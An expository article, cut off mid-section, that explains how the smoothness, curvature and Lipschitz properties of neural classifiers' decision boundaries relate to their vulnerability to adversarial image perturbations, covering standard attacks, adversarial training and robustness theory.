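# Smoothness of decision boundaries and the vulnerability of neural classifiers to adversarial perturbations

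## What do "decision boundary", "adversarial perturbation" and "smoothness" mean?

A neural classifier is a network that assigns an input, in this field usually an image, one of a fixed list of labels. Modern classifiers label ordinary photographs accurately, but for almost any image that such a network labels correctly, an attacker can find a change, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes the label wrong. These changes are called adversarial perturbations, and researchers have studied them intensively since about 2013. A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one per label, and a faint change can alter the label only if the edge of a region is close to the image. One recurring idea is that adversarial perturbations exist because these edges are too jagged, and that a network with smoother edges would be harder to fool. Whether that is right depends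 a good deal on what "smooth" means, and the literature uses the word for at least four different properties.

### Class scores and the decision boundary

The input to a classifier is a list of numbers, $x$. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, such as dog, horse and ship. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The network computes a score $f_i(x)$, called a logit, for each class $i$, and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. Most networks then apply the softmax, which turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. This keeps the scores in the same order, so it never changes the label.

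Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, describe the boundary between two classes through the difference of their scores:

$$F_{ij}(x) = f_i(x) - f_j(x).$$

Class $i$ outscores class $j$ where this difference is positive, and the boundary between them is the set of inputs where it equals zero. With more than two classes, the tied classes must also have the highest score. If dog and horse tie but ship scores higher than both, the point lies inside the ship region. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) includes this condition by defining the decision boundary as the set of inputs at which two classes share the highest score.

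Multiplying every logit by 1,000 also multiplies every difference $F_{ij}$ by 1,000, but the zeros of $F_{ij}$ stay in place. The decision boundary therefore doesn't move, although the output now changes much faster as the input changes.

### Perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation is a small vector $\delta$ for which the network gives $x + \delta$ a wrong label. Two norms, or rules for measuring length, are commonly used to define "small". The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length, $\sqrt{\sum_k \delta_k^2}$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_k |\delta_k|$, so an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$ may alter every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$.

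On CIFAR-10 the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit is 8/255. Image files commonly store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by up to eight steps. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the norm on the grounds that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, and a classifier should not respond to differences below that precision. The usual $\ell_2$ limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, so a classifier's score under one limit is a poor guide to its score under the other.

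The boundary distance of an image is the length of the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary:

$$d(x) = \min \{\, \|\delta\| : x+\delta \text{ lies on the decision boundary} \,\}.$$

Mickisch and colleagues point out that nobody can compute this minimum distance exactly for deep networks. A successful attack gives an upper bound, since the boundary can be no farther away than the size of the perturbation that crossed it. Robust accuracy, a coarser measure, is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried at a fixed $\varepsilon$.

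A perturbation's direction matters as much as its length. In their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) note that random noise has to be very strong to fool a typical network, so the decision boundary is far from the input in most directions. Adversarial perturbations exist because the boundary is close to the input in a few directions.

### How attacks find the boundary

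Training a network means computing the gradient of a loss, a number that is high when the network favours wrong labels, and adjusting the weights to lower it. An attacker can leave the weights alone and take the gradient with respect to the image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does this once:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)),$$

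where $L$ is the loss and $y$ the correct label. Every value moves by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. To see why so slight a step is enough, take a score that is a plain weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. The step shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs while the change to each one stays the same. With random noise the contributions mostly cancel. The three authors tried the method on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%; at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the error rose to 99%. That model's boundary is perfectly flat, which is already awkward for the idea that jaggedness is to blame.

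Deep networks are not linear, and the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide a little way off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps. It recomputes the gradient at each one and pulls the image back whenever it strays beyond $\varepsilon$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right),$$

with $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the pulling back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. The number of steps still counts. One of their CIFAR-10 networks labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.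 *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) likewise warns that robust accuracy is very sensitive to how the attack is configured.

A network can also defeat gradient-based attacks without being any safer. In gradient masking, the gradients are useless to the attacker, but adversarial perturbations still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some contained steps with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some ran computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of the seven completely and one in part. The paper also lists signs of gradient masking: an attack works better with one step than with many, an attacker who cannot see inside the network does better than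 one who can, or an attack without any size limit still fails on some images.

Large logits alone can cause gradient masking. When the probability of the correct class rounds to one, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Its accuracy was 79.67% under an attack on the cross-entropy, but 40.22% under a set of varied attacks. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the decision boundary, made ordinary PGD far more effective.

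That set of varied attacks is AutoAttack, which became the standard test because it needs no tuning. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. When Croce and Hein retested 49 published models, robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 for eight. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) then made AutoAttack the basis of a public leaderboard. AutoAttack remains the accepted protocol in 2026, though its designers offered it as a minimal test, and the leaderboard's maintainers also invite attacks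 tailored to particular defences.

### Adversarial training

The most dependable defence turns the attack into part of the training. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. In practice PGD perturbs each batch of training images against the current network, and an ordinary training step then adjusts the weights on the perturbed versions. The inner attack has to be a good one. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples and cut the error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9% on handwritten digits, but Mądry's group found that at larger $\varepsilon$ this teaches a network to handle a narrow set of one-step perturbations and leaves it open to PGD. Training against PGD itself was among the two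 defences in the 2018 case study that did not depend on masked gradients.

Robust models are less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel (2026) collected the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at the 8/255 limit in *VanillaBench*. They average 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack, and their clean accuracy is about 7.6 points lower than that of conventionally trained networks of the same or similar design. The most robust model reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. A perfect robust score is probably not attainable. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people score only about 90% on AutoAttack images, because roughly a tenth of the perturbed images no longer fit their original label.

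### Four meanings of "smooth"

The commonest meaning concerns speed. A function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if $K$ is the smallest number for which

$$|F(x) - F(x')| \le K \,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. A small constant means that the output can never change fast. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, states the usual view that a smaller constant gives a smoother mapping and with it more resistance to noise and adversarial perturbations.

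Boundary curvature is how sharply the surface $F_{ij} = 0$ bends. A circle of radius $R$ has curvature $1/R$, and a straight line has zero curvature. A surface in many dimensions has many principal curvatures, each for a different direction.

Function frequency describes how often the output goes up and down as the input moves along a path. Along a line with position $z$, $\sin(2\pi k z)$ completes $k$ cycles per unit of distance, so it is smoother when $k$ is low. Spatial frequency is a property of the image. A sky that darkens slowly from top to bottom has low spatial frequency, and a checkerboard of single pixels has the highest that the grid allows. A network is smooth with respect to spatial frequency if adding a faint checkerboard barely changes its scores.

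A network can be smooth in one of these ways and not in another. If the score is a weighted sum of pixels, the boundary is always flat, but scaling up the weights can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large. Conversely, the function $F(a,b) = 0.001\,(b - \sin 10a)$ on a plane has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.01, so its output changes slowly everywhere, but its boundary is a tight wave whose crests have a curvature of 100.

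The two kinds of frequency can also differ within one function. If the weights in the sum form a checkerboard, the score rises in a straight line, so its function frequency is as low as possible, yet it responds only to the finest pattern an image can hold. The sine of a large multiple of average brightness oscillates rapidly but depends only on the coarsest feature of the image. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) distinguishes the two kinds, but many discussions of "high-frequency" networks do not.

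Even under one definition of smoothness, a single number can be misleading. Kim and Kratsios (2026), in *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum*, compared CIFAR-10 networks from six training recipes. They measured how far the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class departs from a straight line across three evenly spaced points. The recipes differed by at most a factor of 1.3 when the points were far apart, but by a factor of 11 or more at a spacing of a quarter of a unit, and their ranking changed with the spacing.

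### Spectral bias

Networks trained by gradient descent fit the low-frequency components of a function before the high-frequency ones, a tendency called spectral bias. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones had up to ten times the amplitude. Part of their explanation is that strong high-frequency components require a large Lipschitz constant, which requires large weights, and weights grow only gradually during training. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives that, in a simplified two-layer network, the time to learn a component of frequency $k$ grows as $k^2$.

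The boundary develops in the same order. In *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021), a network trained for 10,000 passes through the data on an artificial classification task formed the broad bends of its boundary early and the fine ones late. On real photographs, the pattern varies across the input space. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured the output along straight paths between pairs of CIFAR-10 images and found that, during training, it became smoother between images of the same class and more abrupt between images of different classes.

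So it is not obvious that a robust network should be smooth. The argument that it should be rests mostly on the Lipschitz constant. Mądry and colleagues illustrate the opposing argument with a drawing in which a straight line separates two groups of points. Once each point is surrounded by a square of allowed perturbations, the line cuts through some of the squares, and a boundary that avoids them all has to bend more. The two positions need not conflict, because a function can change slowly and still have a winding boundary. The remaining questions are how much each kind of smoothness implies about boundary distance, what measurements on trained networks have found, and whether a change of architecture that makes a network respond more to high frequencies also makes it easier to attack.

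## Does a smooth boundary keep inputs far from it?

A smooth boundary does not generally keep inputs far from it. Even a flat boundary can pass very close to every image in a collection, and a boundary full of tight bends can stay well away from all of them. But smoothness combined with another quantity, such as the size of the score gap, can guarantee a minimum distance.

### Flat boundaries nearby, wavy boundaries far away

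Take a linear classifier that sorts CIFAR-sized images into two classes by the sign of $F(x) = w\cdot x + b$, where each of the 3,072 weights is either +1 or −1. Its boundary is completely flat. Within an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$, the strongest attack on such a classifier is the FGSM step, $\delta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. At 8/255 it moves the score by

$$w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\sum_k |w_k| = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1 = \tfrac{8}{255}\times 3072 \approx 96.$$

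Random changes of the same size typically move the score by only about 1.7.

Whether 96 is enough to change the label depends on how far the scores are from zero. For a linear classifier, the $\ell_\infty$ distance to the boundary is exactly $|F(x)|/\|w\|_1$. Suppose the plus and minus signs are scattered at random over the image, the pixel values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and $b$ puts the boundary at the average score. A typical score then has size about 16, so the boundary distance is about 16/3072, or 1.3 brightness steps out of 255, and the attack succeeds on practically every image.

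If every weight is +1 instead, the score measures total brightness. Suppose the classes are dark images with a mean brightness of 0.25 and light images with a mean of 0.75. With the boundary halfway between them, every image scores either 768 or −768. Each image is 0.25 from the boundary, or about 64 brightness steps, and shifting its score by 96 doesn't change its label. The two boundaries are equally flat, and the two scores have the same Lipschitz constant. The distances differ because the all-plus weights line up with the way the classes differ, while the scattered weights don't.

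Goodfellow and colleagues built their "linear explanation" of adversarial perturbations on this arithmetic. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier accounts had blamed extreme nonlinearity. Designers favour components such as the ReLU, which passes on positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. A linear score cannot stay nearly constant around each training image and still separate the classes, though a deep network could in principle learn to do so. As evidence, they pointed to their one-step attack, which treats the network as if it were linear. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, the attack raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87.15%.

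*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that networks behave linearly by examining how many of a ReLU network's linear pieces a straight path crosses. An image and its FGSM counterpart usually lay on different pieces, and the network was markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. So real networks are not simply linear models in the directions that matter to an attacker. The arithmetic for linear classifiers still holds, and it shows that a flat boundary offers no protection by itself.

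For the opposite case, let the boundary in a plane be the curve $x_2 = 0.1\sin(kx_1)$. A curve $x_2 = g(x_1)$ has curvature

$$\frac{|g''|}{(1+g'^2)^{3/2}}.$$

At a crest the slope $g'$ is zero and $|g''|$ reaches its largest value, so the maximum curvature is $0.1k^2$. With $k = 100$ that is 1,000, the curvature of a circle of radius 0.001. But the height of the waves doesn't depend on $k$. The whole curve lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so an input at $x_2 = 1$ is at least 0.9 away from it, however large the curvature becomes. Flattening the boundary completely would raise that minimum only to 1.

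Distance restricts curvature when the boundary curves around the input. An input with boundary distance $d$ sits at the centre of a ball of radius $d$ that the boundary cannot enter. At its nearest point, a boundary that curves around the input cannot curve more tightly than this ball, so its radius of curvature there must be at least $d$. Paiton and colleagues note this constraint in their work on measuring curvature. The constraint doesn't apply where the boundary bulges towards the input, as the crests of the sine curve do when seen from $x_2 = 1$.

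### What a Lipschitz constant guarantees

Because rescaling the logits changes the Lipschitz constant but not the boundary, a Lipschitz constant implies nothing about boundary distance until one also knows the scores. Let $F$ be the lead of the correct class over a rival, with Lipschitz constant $K$. At any point $x'$ where the two classes tie, $F(x') = 0$, so

$$F(x) = |F(x) - F(x')| \le K\,\|x - x'\|, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad d(x) \ge \frac{F(x)}{K}.$$

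If there are several rival classes, the guaranteed distance is the smallest of these ratios. Rescaling the logits multiplies $F$ and $K$ by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio.

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) gives the rule in terms of the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the whole list of logits. The guaranteed radius is the gap between the top two logits, divided by $L$ and multiplied by 1/2 for the $\ell_\infty$ norm or about 0.71 for the $\ell_2$ norm. The extra factor is needed because one perturbation can lower the leading logit and raise its rival at the same time. The rule holds against every possible attack, but it is hard to apply in practice. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey, points out that an ordinarily trained network has some Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its value. Researchers who want the guarantee usually build the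 network from layers that each have a constant of at most one.

The guaranteed distance can also be far smaller than the actual distance, because $K$ is the steepest slope anywhere. The earlier slowly changing function with the wavy boundary, $F(a,b) = 0.001\,(b - \sin 10a)$, has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.01. Its value at the point $(0, 2)$ is 0.002, so the guaranteed distance is about 0.2, but the boundary is about 1.01 away.

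A small Lipschitz constant also does not make the boundary smoother. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that any reasonable division of the input space into two classes is the sign of some function with Lipschitz constant one. One such function is the signed distance to the boundary, which is the distance counted as positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving an input by some length changes its signed distance by at most that length, however contorted the boundary is. The paper also reports fitting an almost fractal boundary with a network whose Lipschitz constant was at most one. For the signed distance, the guarantee $F(x)/K$ equals the true boundary distance at every point. The case for Lipschitz constraints therefore depends on whether training can give images a large score lead while the slope stays limited, not on whether the boundary is simple.

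### How curvature of the loss shortens the guaranteed radius

There is a result that ties curvature to distance directly, but the curvature in it belongs to the loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, considered two classes and the usual loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The label becomes wrong when that probability drops below one half, which is when the loss passes $t = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. Write $c = t - \ell(x)$ for the gap between the present loss and this threshold, $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and $H$ for the matrix of its second derivatives. For a small perturbation $\delta$, assume that

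$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta .$$

The gradient term can add at most $\|g\|\,\|\delta\|$, which happens when the perturbation points along the gradient. The curvature term can add at most $\tfrac12\nu\|\delta\|^2$, where $\nu$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$, that is, the upward curvature of the loss in the direction where it is greatest. A perturbation that changes the label has to close the gap, so it must satisfy

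$$\|g\|\,\|\delta\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu\|\delta\|^2 \ge c .$$

Solving the quadratic gives the smallest length that could possibly be enough:

$$\|\delta\| \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right).$$

Moving along $u$, the direction of greatest curvature, gives an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. The loss initially rises at a rate of $|g\cdot u|$ in this direction, so replacing $\|g\|$ with $|g\cdot u|$ in the same formula gives a length that is certainly enough to reach the boundary. The two limits are equal when the gradient points along $u$. On CIFAR-10 images, the average alignment between the gradient and $u$ was 0.43 for an ordinary network, where 1 would be perfect alignment and two random directions would give about 0.02.

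With a gradient of length 1 and a gap of 0.5, which corresponds to a network that gives the correct class a probability of about 82%, the formulas give these values:

| Loss curvature $\nu$ | Guaranteed radius | Length that suffices, at alignment 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

At high curvature the gradient has little effect, and the radius shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$, so a hundredfold increase in curvature cuts it by a factor of about ten. This result motivated CURE, a training method that penalises loss curvature. The CURE paper also contrasts the result with the linear explanation, arguing that if a loss that bends upwards lets an attacker reach the threshold sooner, then more linear behaviour near the data should help. The two claims are compatible because a linear loss can still be steep, and the formula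 compares losses of different curvature with the same gradient and the same gap.

Those two conditions are a serious restriction, because training rarely changes one of the three quantities alone. The curvature in the formula is also that of the loss, not the boundary. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, but its loss is curved because of the softmax and the logarithm.

Rescaling the logits can make the approximation badly wrong. If a linear classifier's score has slope 1, an image with score 1 lies at distance 1 from the boundary, and the formula gives 1.03. Multiplying the logits by ten leaves the true distance at 1, but the formula then gives a "guaranteed" radius of about 17. The classifier is now so confident that its loss is almost flat around the image, so a quadratic curve fitted there misses the steep rise near the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues themselves warn that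 small gradients can create a false sense of robustness. Their formula supports a link between curvature and distance only where the quadratic approximation holds along the whole path to the boundary.

### Random directions and the worst direction

Boundary curvature does have a well-understood influence on how the distance varies between directions. Suppose the boundary near an input is flat and lies at distance $r$, and let $n$ be the unit vector pointing straight at it. Someone who walks from the input in another direction $v$, also of unit length, reaches the boundary after a distance of

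$$\frac{r}{|n\cdot v|},$$

counting steps backwards as well as forwards. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of a unit vector add up to one, so for a random direction each of them averages $1/d$. The overlap $|n\cdot v|$ is therefore typically about $1/\sqrt d$, and the walk is about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the shortest route. For CIFAR-10 images, with $d = 3{,}072$, the factor is about 55. For networks that take larger photographs from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, it is about 400.

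Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this and extended it to an attacker who can search only a random $m$-dimensional subspace for the best perturbation. The projection of $n$ onto such a subspace is about $\sqrt{m/d}$ times as long as $n$, so the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary within the subspace is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the boundary distance. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the best unrestricted one, which may still be too faint to see.

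The three authors then showed that the rule still holds if the boundary curves slightly. At each boundary point, they took the largest ball on each side that touches the point without crossing the boundary, and kept the smaller of the two. They defined the curvature $\kappa$ as the inverse of the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. The theorem requires $\kappa r$ to be below a small constant times $m/d$. For a single random direction, with two classes, CIFAR-sized images and an 80% probability that the result holds, the theorem's constants require a radius of curvature more than 16 million times the distance to the boundary.

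In practice the rule holds much more widely than the theorem guarantees. Fawzi and colleagues computed the shortest perturbations in random subspaces for four networks, with 1,000 images each, and divided their lengths by the predicted ones. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 in every case, down to subspaces with 1% of the dimensions. They inferred that the boundaries of these networks have little curvature. That is plausible for random directions, but a test on random subspaces could easily miss a few directions in which the boundary bends sharply.

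Contrary to a common intuition, a flat boundary widens the gap between average and worst-case behaviour. Random noise must be $\sqrt d$ times as strong as the best attack to cross it, so the input looks safe to anyone who tests it with noise. If the boundary were a sphere centred on the input, noise and the best attack would need the same strength. The theorem takes the boundary distance $r$ as given, so it does not show that flatness makes $r$ larger.

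### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes the label of most images when added to them. It is surprising that such patterns exist, because each image has its own direction to the nearest boundary point. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) gave two explanations, one for flat boundaries and one for curved ones. Both assume that every image is at distance 1 from the boundary, so they address how images share directions.

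If the boundaries are flat, a universal pattern exists when the vectors from the images to their nearest boundaries lie almost entirely in a subspace of low dimension $m$. A random pattern of length $\rho$ in that subspace has a component of about $\rho/\sqrt m$ along each of these vectors, so a length of order $\sqrt m$ moves most images across a boundary, if one can either add or subtract the pattern. A linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine such dimensions, which suggests a length of about 3, compared with 55 for random noise on CIFAR-10. The constants in the proof are loose, so it guarantees success for 80% of images only at a length of about 25. For deep networks, $m$ is usually larger than the number of classes, and the flat model does not explain universal perturbations as small as those found in practice.

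Curvature supplies the missing part. Draw the plane that contains an image, its nearest boundary point and some direction along the boundary. Put the image at height 0 and let the boundary follow

$$y = 1 - \kappa s^2,$$

where $s$ is the distance sideways. If $\kappa$ is zero, a purely sideways step never reaches the boundary. If $\kappa$ is positive, the boundary curls round the image and a sideways step meets it at $s = \kappa^{-1/2}$, which is 10 for $\kappa = 0.01$ and about 3 for $\kappa = 0.1$. When the boundaries of most images curl inwards along the same set of $m$ directions, one sideways step serves for all of them. The theorem guarantees a universal perturbation with a length of roughly

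$$\frac{\kappa^{-1}}{\sqrt m} + \kappa^{-1/2},$$

with a further factor in the first term that depends on the share of images to be fooled. The first term allows for the chance that the pattern points slightly away from some image's nearest boundary point.

The proof also shows how to construct a perturbation by finding the shared directions and drawing a random pattern from them. On a small CIFAR-10 network, random patterns drawn from directions estimated on 100 images changed the labels of nearly 85% of other images, at a fifth of the strength that ordinary random noise needs. An earlier search algorithm reached a similar rate but required at least 2,000 images. The experiment is a demanding test of a geometric theory because the method never searches for patterns that fool the network.

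The sign of the curvature matters because a boundary that bends away from the image makes sideways steps less dangerous than a flat boundary would. Averaging over bends in both directions could therefore hide the effect. The theorem concerns how many directions are dangerous and how widely images share them. An ordinary attacker, who can choose a new perturbation for each image, can already reach the boundary with one of length 1.

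### The share of inputs near the boundary

A sine-wave boundary does no harm to inputs far above it, but it can matter a great deal if many inputs lie among the waves. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, make this precise with what they call the boundary susceptibility probability. For a classifier $f$ and an attack radius $r$, measured in the $\ell_2$ norm, it is the probability that a random input $X$ has a differently labelled point within reach:

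$$B_r(f) = P\left(\text{some } x' \text{ with } \|x'-X\|_2 \le r \text{ has } f(x') \ne f(X)\right).$$

If inputs are spread evenly over a square of side 1 and a straight boundary runs across its middle, the probability that an input lies within a small distance $r$ of the boundary is $2r$. If the boundary is instead the curve $x_2 = 0.1\sin(100x_1)$, which is about 6.5 times as long, the probability rises to about $13r$ for very small $r$. In this setting, waviness puts more inputs close to the boundary because it adds boundary where the inputs are.

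The probability covers most of what an attack adds to a classifier's errors. Let there be two labels, 0 and 1, and let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability that an input $x$ has label 1. Some inputs may be genuinely ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier, which predicts 1 wherever $\eta(x) \ge 1/2$, makes some errors. Write $\mathcal E_0(f)$ for the amount by which the ordinary error of $f$ exceeds that minimum, and $\mathcal E_r(f)$ for the amount by which its error under attack exceeds the same minimum. Then, for every classifier and every distribution of data,

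$$\tfrac12\left(\mathcal E_0(f) + B_r(f)\right) \;\le\; \mathcal E_r(f) \;\le\; \mathcal E_0(f) + B_r(f).$$

The proof works one input $x$ at a time. If $f$ gives the same label to every point the attacker can reach from $x$, the attacker cannot change the label, and the excess error is the ordinary one. If both labels occur within reach, the attacker can always produce the wrong one, so the error is 1. The best classifier without an attacker errs with probability $\tfrac12 - \Delta$, where $\Delta = |\eta(x) - \tfrac12|$, so the excess is $\tfrac12 + \Delta$, which is between $\tfrac12$ and 1. Comparing each case with the sum in brackets and averaging over all inputs gives both inequalities.

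A dip in the true probability $\eta$ can limit how small a classifier makes this total. Suppose that somewhere $\eta$ rises above one half and then dips below it over a stretch of width $h$. The classifier can erase the dip by predicting one label throughout, which mislabels a piece of width about $h$. Or it can retain the dip by following it, which leaves the inputs within about $r$ of the new boundary open to attack. If the dip has depth $h^\beta$, erasing adds about $h \times h^\beta = h^{\beta+1}$ to the total and retaining adds about $r$, so the classifier adds at least the smaller of the two. The hardest dips are those for which the two amounts are equal, so $h = r^{1/(\beta+1)}$.

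The exponent $\beta$ is the smoothness of $\eta$. At $\beta = 0.5$ the true probability may change as abruptly as a square root does near zero. At $\beta = 1$ it has a finite Lipschitz constant, and at $\beta = 3$ its slope and second derivative must also change gradually. A second exponent, $\alpha$, limits how common ambiguous inputs are: the share of inputs with $\Delta \le t$ is at most of order $t^\alpha$. This margin exponent restricts the number of dips. If $M$ of them take up a total width of $Mh$ and have depth $h^\beta$, then $Mh$ can be at most about $h^{\alpha\beta}$, which allows $M = h^{\alpha\beta-1}$. When $\alpha\beta$ is below one, the total cost is

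$$Mr = r\,h^{\alpha\beta-1} = r^{\,\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)} .$$

When $\alpha\beta$ is above one, a single boundary crossing already gives the worst case, which is of order $r$. When $\alpha\beta = 1$ and $\beta$ is above one, the worst case has an extra logarithmic factor.

With a margin exponent of 0.5, the adversarial cost scales as $r^{0.5}$ for smoothness 0.5, $r^{0.75}$ for smoothness 1, and $r$ for smoothness 3, where the theory requires at least two input dimensions. At $r = 0.01$, ignoring constants, the costs are 0.1, about 0.03 and 0.01. For smoothness 1 and $r = 0.0001$, the cost can be found by adding up the dips. There are ten, each 0.01 wide and contributing 0.0001, for a total of 0.001.

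Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can do better on the hardest problems of this kind, and that a suitable method does as well. With $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions, the best achievable excess error under attack is of order

$$n^{-\bar\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\bar\beta+d)} + \psi(r),$$

where $\psi(r)$ is the adversarial cost. The smoothness of $\eta$ may differ between input coordinates. The learning term depends on $\bar\beta$, the harmonic mean over all coordinates, but the adversarial cost depends only on the least smooth one. If 3,071 coordinates have smoothness 3 and one has 0.5, the mean is still about 2.995, yet the adversarial cost scales as $r^{0.5}$. More training data shrinks the learning term and leaves the adversarial cost untouched, because on the hardest problems even a classifier built with full knowledge of $\eta$ would have to pay it.

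The result is a reason to prefer smoother boundaries. To reach the best rate under attack, the classifier has to average over regions about $r^{1/(\beta+1)}$ wide, which is far wider than the attack radius $r$. With smoothness $\beta = 1$ and $r = 0.01$, the width is 0.1, and the classifier loses some accuracy because averaging erases true detail finer than this. When $\eta$ is rough enough, no classifier can have both the best ordinary rate and the best rate under attack for a certain range of attack radii. The penalty can be slight. In the paper's worked example, requiring the best ordinary rate multiplies the error under attack by a factor that grows as $n^{1/24}$, which is still below two at a million examples.

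The theorems concern the smoothness of the true label probabilities, not of a trained network, so they give no reason to expect that a network with a smoother output or a less curved boundary will have a smaller boundary susceptibility probability. They also assume that inputs fill the whole input space and that some are truly ambiguous. Photographs are different, because a picture of a dog usually remains a picture of a dog when each pixel value changes by eight steps. If gaps wider than $2r$ separate the true classes, some classifier makes no errors and has no input within $r$ of its boundary, so susceptibility is no longer unavoidable. Most failures of image networks therefore seem to come from boundaries placed where the true classes do not meet. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether boundary susceptibility helps explain why neural networks are much more sensitive in some directions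 than in others.

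## How is the shape of a boundary measured?

The decision boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,071 dimensions, so nobody can view it directly. Projecting it onto a page distorts distances and can put distant points in the same place, as Paiton and colleagues point out. A flat slice through the input space preserves distances but shows only two dimensions at a time. Researchers therefore use numerical measures, each describing one aspect of the boundary's shape. Different measures can give very different results. For example, the boundary of a ReLU network has zero curvature almost everywhere under one definition and infinite curvature under another.

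### Curvature at a point

Principal curvatures describe how the boundary bends at a single point. Let $F$ be the difference between two class scores, as before, and take a point where $F = 0$. The gradient $\nabla F$ is perpendicular to the boundary there, and dividing it by its length gives the unit normal $n$. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how $F$ bends in every direction, including directions that leave the boundary. The shape operator keeps only the bending along the boundary:

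$$S = -\frac{PHP}{\|\nabla F\|}, \qquad P = I - nn^{\top}.$$

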